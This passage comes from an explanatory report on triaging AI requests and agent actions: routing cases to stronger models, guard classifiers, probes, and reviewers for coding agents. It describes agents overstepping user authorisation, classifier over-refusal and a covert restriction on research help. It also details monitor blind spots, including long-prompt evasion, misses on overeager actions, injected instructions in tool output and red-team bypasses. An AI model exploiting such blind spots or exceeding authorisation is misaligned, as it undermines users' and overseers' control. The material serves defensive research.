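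The main tests used four datasets: chats about online harm, clinical notes, doctor–patient conversations and tool use. When up to 35% of cases could go to a 27-billion-parameter expert, routing by delegation value beat routing by uncertainty by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. The AUROC lead was still 3.8 points when both methods had to send the full 35%, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing better cases.

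The gain was uneven across case types. At a 20% budget, the uncertainty rule escalated 35% of tool-use cases and 11% of the chats about harm, while the delegation-value rule escalated 7.5% and 32%, respectively. The published averages imply that delegation value achieved about 60% more total improvement with about a sixth fewer calls. But on tool use alone, the uncertainty rule achieved more total improvement because it escalated almost five times as many cases. Delegation value leaves out L, so an operator who worries mostly about tool calls would have to multiply it by L or give tool calls their own budget.

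The choice of cases matters more when the expert is weak. Pona and colleagues also used a 1-billion-parameter expert that was worse than the probe on average in all four datasets. The delegation-value probe still found cases in each dataset where this expert helped, and at a 35% budget it beat selection by uncertainty by 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. It also escalated only about 35% of cases when the budget allowed 80%. A rule that must use its whole quota, and that replaces the probe's verdict each time, performs exactly as badly as the expert at a 100% quota.

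These predictions are rough. The rank correlation between predicted and actual delegation value was 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one. The second probe also needs labelled cases with the expert's verdicts (1,380 in this study), and an operator who changes the expert has to retrain the probe.

### Sending one step to a stronger model

A stronger model can take over a single step of a job instead of all of it. *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models of 7 to 14 billion parameters as agents and a leading commercial model as the expert. At each step, the small model proposes five actions and a simple checker scores them. A router then estimates the chance that the run will fail if the small model continues. The router uses 15 numbers, including the small model's uncertainty, the spread of the checker's scores and how far the run has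 progressed. If the estimate is above a threshold, the expert takes that step.

The team disrupted the runs with faults such as broken tools and missing information. Each cell gives the share of runs that succeeded, then the share of steps that went to the expert.

| Routing rule | Programming (HumanEval+) | Household tasks in text (TextWorld) | Shell tasks (TerminalBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 91.9% / 0% | 64.6% / 0% | 81.1% / 0% |
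| Token uncertainty | 92.9% / 0.8% | 64.6% / 0% | 87.4% / 4.1% |
| Fixed rules on checker scores | 97.4% / 26.6% | 98.4% / 99.9% | 95.0% / 66.0% |
| R2V | 94.3% / 0.6% | 98.2% / 41.7% | 93.3% / 33.9% |
| Expert only | 98.8% / 100% | 98.7% / 100% | 98.1% / 100% |

On the household tasks, the small models failed in more than a third of runs, yet the token-uncertainty rule escalated nothing. R2V closed almost the whole performance gap between the small models and the expert on those tasks, and 72% of it on shell tasks. On programming it closed only 35%, because it escalated few steps. If a failed program has serious consequences, the fixed rules are the better choice, even though they call the expert more than 40 times as often as R2V does.

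R2V's router estimates p, the chance of failure, rather than delegation value. Its training labels mark every step of a failed run as risky, even if the expert would have done no better. This works here because the expert succeeds in about 98% of runs, so it can fix nearly everything the small model gets wrong. An operator whose agent already runs on the best available model has no such expert.

The test sets are also small, with about 13 shell tasks and 25 programming tasks, though the team replayed each task under several disturbances. The main comparison doesn't include a router that picks one model per job, so it doesn't show how much the operator gains by deciding at every step.

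### Running the same model again

An operator without a stronger model can resample, which means having the same model try again. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time. If its attempts fail independently, three attempts will all fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But if the model always fails on one task in ten and always succeeds on the rest, 10% of tasks will stay unsolved however many attempts it makes. With only one attempt per task, the operator can't tell which situation applies. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average, over all tasks, of each task's failure rate raised to the power k.

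Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, provide data that can be used to check which pattern holds. They ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a booking, and compared the final database with the correct one. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks never solved | Tasks always solved | Share of failures from never-solved tasks |
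|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 241 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 128 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 231 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 68 | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do about equally well on a single attempt, but after 20 attempts GPT-6 Astra still has 29% of the tasks unsolved, compared with 6% for Kimi-K3. Resampling is therefore a reasonable plan for Kimi-K3 but a poor one for GPT-6 Astra. This difference would not be visible in a benchmark that publishes only average success.

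The table also suggests that Kimi-K3 is a better destination for the tasks GPT-6 Astra fails. Kimi-K3 left only 31 tasks unsolved, so it must have solved at least 116 of the 147 that GPT-6 Astra never solved, though perhaps only once in 20 attempts. Models differ in the same way on *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis. Where the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra got each task right in all three attempts or wrong in all three, while GLM-5.3-Flash's results varied between attempts.

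In these figures, a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the operator needs a way to tell which attempt succeeded. In 67% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had changed a record and finished normally, and its last tool response showed no error. They also reset the database before every attempt, whereas in a live system the first attempt may already have refunded the wrong customer. Resampling is therefore safest for actions that the operator can hold before they run.

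Operators without a checker often treat agreement between samples as a sign that the answer is right. That fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats with the same meaning in each of 15 further samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, which measures differences in meaning between samples, had an AUROC of 0.46 on such errors and 0.88 on others. The paper also finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, which would make agreement less informative for reasoning models.

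Repeated errors partly depend on how the question is presented. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on difficult multiple-choice science questions. On 28% of them, the model was confidently wrong no matter who ran the test, though the answer key may have been wrong for a few. When the options were reordered, the model's most common answer had the same content in only 56% of cases. Shuffling the options would therefore expose some errors that plain resampling repeats.

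When a model is the reviewer, asking it to review the same case again adds almost nothing. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on factual claims, mathematics, code and common misconceptions. Repeated votes by the same model had a median error correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes lowered the average loss by only 0.001. The error correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6.

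For equally accurate reviewers, they show that the error rate of a very large majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

where a is each reviewer's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. If reviewers are 80% accurate and their correlation is 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% to about 14%, however many of them vote.

Majority voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

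### Asking the user or refusing

Sometimes no model can settle a case, because the missing fact is what the user wants. For example, a user may or may not have meant for an agent to delete a folder. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model that decides whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. It asks when the action is acceptable in itself but its purpose or target is unclear, and refuses when the action is unacceptable whatever the user intended.

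The training data came from existing benchmarks and from agents working with real business software, including team chat, health records and a password manager. Two language models labelled each step, and the team decided the label where the two differed. The table compares the guard with general models on 1,436 test steps.

| Guard | Accuracy | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked | Correctly refused |
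|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

Safety Sentry had an advantage in this comparison because it learned the team's labelling scheme from thousands of examples, while the other models had only a prompt. On an email service that the team left out of training, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to under 5. On that service, it also asked needlessly 16% of the time, compared with 12% for Claude.

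An operator can adjust how often the guard asks by changing a threshold, without retraining the guard. The guard gives a probability to each of three responses, "execute", "ask" and "refuse", and refuses if "refuse" is the most likely. Otherwise it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask", then executes if the result reaches the threshold and asks if it doesn't. With 60% for "execute", 30% for "ask" and 10% for "refuse", the result is 0.67. The guard would execute at a threshold of 0.50, which gave the best balance of the two errors for a database service. It would ask at 0.78, the best setting for the password manager.

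The right response can also depend on the user's preferences. Chen and colleagues tested pairs of cases where adding a note about those preferences changed the correct response. Safety Sentry's accuracy fell from 88.4% without the note to 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%.

About a third of the test steps called for a question, far more than in most real traffic. If the guard asked a needless question on 5% of the harmless calls in the earlier example, people would get about 5,000 questions a day, compared with the 417 reviews in the three-stage cascade. The guard also takes 1.57 seconds per step, which makes the agent about 42% slower. The number of questions and the delay are both reasons to put a screen that needs less compute in front of the guard.

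### Letting the model decide

An agent can also decide for itself when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions in five domains: hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments, film preferences, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each model first made a prediction, usually after being told how accurate a simple rule was for cases of that kind. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

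This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. Under the expected-cost rule, GPT-5-mini behaves as if an error costs about twice as much as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it costs 11 times as much. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had estimated thresholds above 100%, so no cost ratio would justify their behaviour. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious. An operator who swaps one model for another may therefore see many more or many fewer escalations under the same instructions.

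The models also misjudged their accuracy, overestimating it in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

Instructions about costs helped more when the model also reasoned. The team set the cost of an error at four times that of an escalation, so the right threshold was again 75%, and counted how often the models made the cheaper choice:

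| Model | No cost information | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation: take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. It chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data. But the hint supplied the accuracy, the one number that is hard to get, and training did not teach the model to estimate it. Without the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly on that. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as an escalation.

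A system outside the model can learn from experience to predict whether help would improve an answer. Kiyani and colleagues compared such a learned score with three models' own decisions to seek help on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. When both methods missed the same share of cases where help would have mattered, the score led to fewer requests for help in all 12 combinations of model and task. Using the model's stated confidence instead was unreliable, and on some tasks it led to far more requests than the model's own decisions did.

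## What have triage systems in use achieved?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have used triage in their products and published results. They know more about compute and false alarms than about misses, because they can count the requests their screens flag but not the harmful ones they miss.

### A probe on every conversation

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with, and Anthropic uses it to generate training examples. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version increased compute use by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

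In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system as a cascade. The screen is a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. Like the stakes probes, it adds almost no compute.

The probe has to give a usable score at every token, because Anthropic streams answers to the user. One stray high score on a harmless word could cut off a good answer. To prevent this, the team averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time during training. In use, the system keeps a running average that mixes each new score with the previous average, so it needs to store only one number.

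The labels cause another problem, because each one describes a whole exchange. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The team avoided this by weighting the training error at each token t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where z_t is the averaged raw score at that token and the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange. A token with a score of −4 gets about 1,100 times less weight than one with a score of +3. The probe can then rate the shared paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a lot. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and the two together worked best.

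If the running score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the prompt and the answer together. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

A probe score of +2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25, which converts to a 44% probability of harm. Keeping the probe's score helps because the two checks make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people hired to get past the safeguards), the probe's and classifier's rankings were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores also let fewer attacks through. As in any cascade, though, the second check can't correct the first check's misses.

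### Where the fortyfold saving comes from

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single approach got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Relative compute | Live queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Found per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
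| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The published 40-fold reduction in compute is the drop from 150 to 3.5. Compared with the older design in the first row, the reduction is about 29-fold. Triage doesn't account for all of it, because a newer classifier and better software alone cut compute by a factor of three.

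The team's figures imply that triage cut compute by a factor of about 14. Adding a small classifier in front, which escalated about 10% of traffic, cut it by a factor of 1.8. That classifier then used 77% of the remaining compute. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute lowers the total from 27.8 to about 6.4, and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% lowers it to 3.5. Anthropic estimates the final overhead at roughly 1% if the system guards Claude Opus 4.

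For a month from December 2025, the team ran the final system on live traffic without acting on its verdicts. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the 2025 design as rebuilt for this study. The headline drop of 87% is not like-for-like, because it is measured against the original 2025 system, which refused 0.38%. Both intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one.

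The cascade made a very sensitive screen usable. Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500. If the probe refused everything it flagged, more than a hundred times as many exchanges would be refused.

The red-team rates fall steadily down the table, but the counts are very small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the version before it, testers would still find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, which is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. There is little evidence that the probe made the system harder to break, but the more important result for an operator is that a system using a fraction of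 the compute did no worse in testing.

A rate per query also depends on who sends the queries. The paid testers of the two-classifier version found no approach that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside that programme found one.

### A cascade with two thresholds

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the prompt alone. Google DeepMind's cascade lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Only prompts in between go to a language model for a verdict.

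The best result came from pairing a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a weighted error score, Flash alone got 2.04% and the chosen probe alone got 2.64%. The cascade did better than either, and it beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Its error was lowest when Flash judged about 8% of prompts. (If all prompts were equally long, a fiftieth of the cost would mean about 2% of them, so the two figures probably describe different settings.)

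Sending more prompts to Flash beyond the best setting made the results worse, as expected from the earlier discussion of delegation value. Pairing the probe with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than pairing it with Flash at every level of cost. The error bars overlap widely, though, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade matches Flash for far less money than to conclude that it beats Flash.

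The ranking also depends on how errors are weighted. The team gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions 2. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. That may suit a consumer product, where almost every prompt is harmless. But the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those from an automated red-team test, while Flash missed 14% and 21%. An operator more worried about missed attacks would need different thresholds and might choose a different probe.

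The most striking failure was on long prompts. A standard probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in prompts of up to about a million tokens, because a few harmful sentences barely change the average. The chosen probe, which averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average, missed only 3%, although the team trained it entirely on short prompts. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. An agent's prompt grows with every file and tool result, so operators should test any probe at the prompt lengths their agents reach.

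Kramár and colleagues write that this work informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they give error rates only for test sets.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

Triage can also decide which model answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output). If a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

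Anthropic sends a flagged request to a model that can do less damage, instead of to a stronger check. In the cost rule, this lowers L, the loss if the request is harmful. It also lowers h, the loss from wrongly stopping a harmless request, because the user still gets an answer. A low h justifies flagging requests even when the probability of harm is low. Anthropic did so at launch, when it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block although they are probably harmless.

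*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of how much diversions reduce performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for agents, Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would also have passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, the diversions lowered the overall pass rate by 0.8 percentage points, but those tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

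Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since. At the end of June, after a report that researchers had got around the cybersecurity safeguards, it trained a stricter classifier and accepted more false alarms in routine coding. In August, it rewrote the biology rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Diversions for biology fell by about 85%. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Part of the expected drop comes from a policy change that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them.

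Neither percentage comes with a miss rate. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no figure. As in the video moderation test, a drop in escalations may be partly due to the screen missing more.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* sets out the current rules. Biology requests now go to Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. The conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user's message is harmless. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic now applies the same design to a narrow set of requests on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

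Telling users about a diversion lets them report false alarms. At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company withdrew this covert policy after a backlash from researchers and developers. Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among the diversions that users are told about.

### Sending sensitive messages to a safer model

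OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them. OpenAI trains the router on signals such as how often users switch models and whether answers are correct. That September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the router would also send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen.

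Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router decides message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI changed the destination within weeks. According to its *Model Release Notes*, by 3 October 2025 it had trained the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, to handle these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. It then sent them to the fast model so that people in distress would get an answer sooner. By OpenAI's account, the reasoning model was still slower but no longer gave a better answer, so its delegation value had fallen to about zero. OpenAI retired both models from ChatGPT in February 2026, and its release notes up to August name no new destination.

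OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. If a router caught 90% of the messages in the first group and wrongly flagged 1% of all others, more than 99% of the messages it diverted would be false alarms. That would be unacceptable if each one went to a person, but it would do little harm if another model answered instead.

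OpenAI has published no such error rates for the router. It estimates that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80% across these areas, but that measures the models' answers, not whether the router picks the right messages. A router that uses only the current conversation can also miss warning signs from an earlier one. In May 2026, OpenAI described a partial remedy, short notes called safety summaries that carry serious warning signs into later conversations for a limited time.

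### How Claude Code's auto mode works

An agent's commands have to be triaged before they run. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user to approve each command or file change. Auto mode replaces most of those requests with a cascade, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes.

Many actions skip the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them with version control. The user's narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and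 another 43% had rules nearly as broad. If auto mode had applied those rules, the most dangerous commands would have skipped the classifier for almost half of these users.

Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is first told to err on the side of blocking and to answer with a single token, yes or no. If the verdict is to block, the same model gets the same input again with a new final instruction to reason carefully. The second pass can reuse nearly all the computation from the first, so most of the extra computation is for the reasoning.

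The classifier works from more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown outside sources, and bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier also decides whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. It removed tool output because an attacker's instructions would usually appear there. A separate probe scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

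With some text removed from its input, the classifier can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" looked the job up or invented it. But when Anthropic restored that text, the classifier did worse on a test of real dangerous actions. Removing both that text and the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

When an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the classifier checks the instructions before they are sent and checks the second agent's actions when it returns its results. Without the first check, the second agent's classifier would treat the first agent's instructions as the user's, so any action that followed them would look authorised.

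When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends.

### What the second look gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go. In the overeager cases, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

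| | False alarms on real traffic | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token screen | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Screen, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the screen's false alarms, although the same model makes both decisions. Asking a model again changes little, so the gain must come from the new instruction and the time to reason. But the reasoning step also lets through some dangerous actions that the screen had caught, and misses on the overeager set rise by 10 points.

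Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a wrong block. In the earlier example, 20 of 100,000 calls are dangerous, and each dangerous call costs $10,000. If all the calls reach the classifier, the reasoning step lets through about two more dangerous calls, costing $20,800, and prevents about 8,100 wrong blocks. It saves money if a wrong block costs more than about $2.60.

A single retry by the agent may well be less of a burden than that. But a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks and go back to asking the user after about 235 harmless calls with the one-token screen alone, compared with about 5,000 when the reasoning step is added.

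In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user may have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without mentioning that this could overwrite the project's history. Reasoning gives the classifier more chances to find something that looks like permission, which may be why the miss rate rises. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

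The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, about 9 of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The figure measures only the classifier and does not cover harm from actions that skip it. Anthropic recommends auto mode as a replacement for running with no checks, not for careful human review of critical systems.

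### Changes since March

In tests, auto mode blocked far more planted dangerous commands than human approvers did. Anthropic then made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans.

Several changes to the classifier address the March weaknesses. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is now a "hard deny", which the classifier should never approve, even if the user gives permission. For these actions, the classifier can therefore no longer err by reading too much into the user's words. A user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

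The classifier also gets more facts about its surroundings. It receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before the agent uploads code, it receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted, which can determine whether the upload is routine or a serious leak. These facts restore some of the context lost when Anthropic removed the tool output, but not the text in which an attacker could hide instructions. The changes lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7% in a test against synthetic attacks. Anthropic's August announcement has no new result for the 52 real overeager actions.

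Customer reports show how people use auto mode, but they are weaker evidence of safety. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contain a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if each session had 26 checked calls, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call would be enough to produce a block in about 10% of sessions. Gusto would have to look at what the agent was trying to do to know whether the blocks were useful.

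The same report describes users who add their own triage by type of action. An engineer at Gusto goes back to approving each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. All three make the decision themselves, rather than leaving it to the classifier, where a mistake would be harmful or embarrassing, even if the individual action looks safe.

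### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies on a sandbox as its first check, an enclosed environment in which it can read files, edit an approved folder and run local commands, usually without internet access. Actions within those limits run without review. When Codex requests permission to exceed them, OpenAI's *Auto-review* sends the request to a second agent instead of the user.

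*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

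The sandbox thus works like a screen that flags 7.2% of actions, but it doesn't estimate how dangerous an action is. It limits what can go wrong inside and escalates every action that crosses the boundary. Because so few actions are left, OpenAI can use a reasoning model (GPT-5.4 Thinking, at its low setting) to review each one, without a cheaper model to screen them first.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
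|---|---|---|
| Runs without a model check | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, narrow user rules | Anything the sandbox or the user's rules allow |
| Model check | One token, then reasoning if flagged | Reasoning on every request |
| Agent's messages | Withheld | Included, except hidden reasoning |
| Tool output | Withheld | Included |
| Stops after | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |

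The two companies made opposite choices about how much context to give the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer can read tool output and run read-only checks, so it could find out where "job abc123" came from. It is also exposed to anything an attacker has written in the tool output, and to the agent's own account of what it is doing. The companies used different tests, so their results don't show which choice is better.

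In Codex, the user can approve an action that the reviewer denied, but the approval covers only that exact action and one retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account when it checks the retry, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. The reviewer therefore has the user's explicit consent, whereas auto mode's classifier in March often had to infer consent from a loosely worded request.

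When a reviewer handles too many routine requests, OpenAI also advises users to adjust the sandbox instead of making the reviewer more lenient. For example, they can allow a specific folder or a precise command. Broad exceptions defeat the purpose, but Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python".

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the escalated actions that users had approved, a false alarm rate of 0.9% if the users were right. This is higher than auto mode's 0.4%, but it covers only requests that cross the sandbox boundary. The reviewer denied 0.07% of all actions in the 10,000-action example.

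Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of synthetic actions prompted by an attacker's hidden instructions, but 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering. Many of the additional actions it missed in that wider test were ones the researchers also considered minor. On another benchmark, the reviewer caught 96.1% of bad runs, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer rejected any action in it, even a harmless one.

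Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is lower than auto mode's 17%, but OpenAI tested on synthetic cases and Anthropic on real ones. Auto mode also did much better on its synthetic test than on its real one, though the two covered different kinds of action. Auto-review might therefore miss more than a tenth of overeager actions in real work. It would also miss any that stay inside the sandbox, such as deleting a user's only copy of a file in a folder the agent is allowed to edit.

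## How well do people review what reaches them?

The earlier cascade assumed that a person stops 80% of the dangerous calls they review. People stopped 13.6% when Anthropic tested them on Claude Code's permission prompts in 2026.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (14%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

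People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls this problem approval fatigue, where people who have to approve many actions stop paying attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since the testers who click fastest probably also see the most prompts.

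The testers caught just 6 commands that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could stop it, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If the reviewers in the earlier cascade did as badly as these testers, they would release about 15 of the 17 dangerous calls that the model check had flagged. Blocking flagged calls automatically would then be better unless a wrong block cost more than about $375. That threshold was $91 for reviewers who stop 80% of the dangerous calls they see.

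Real reviewers may do better than this. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they risked nothing and knew less about what a command might destroy. They also saw ordinary prompts that hadn't been screened for suspicious commands, whereas a reviewer who knows that a model has flagged a command has a reason to read it. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side in this experiment, so we can't tell how many harmless commands each would have stopped.

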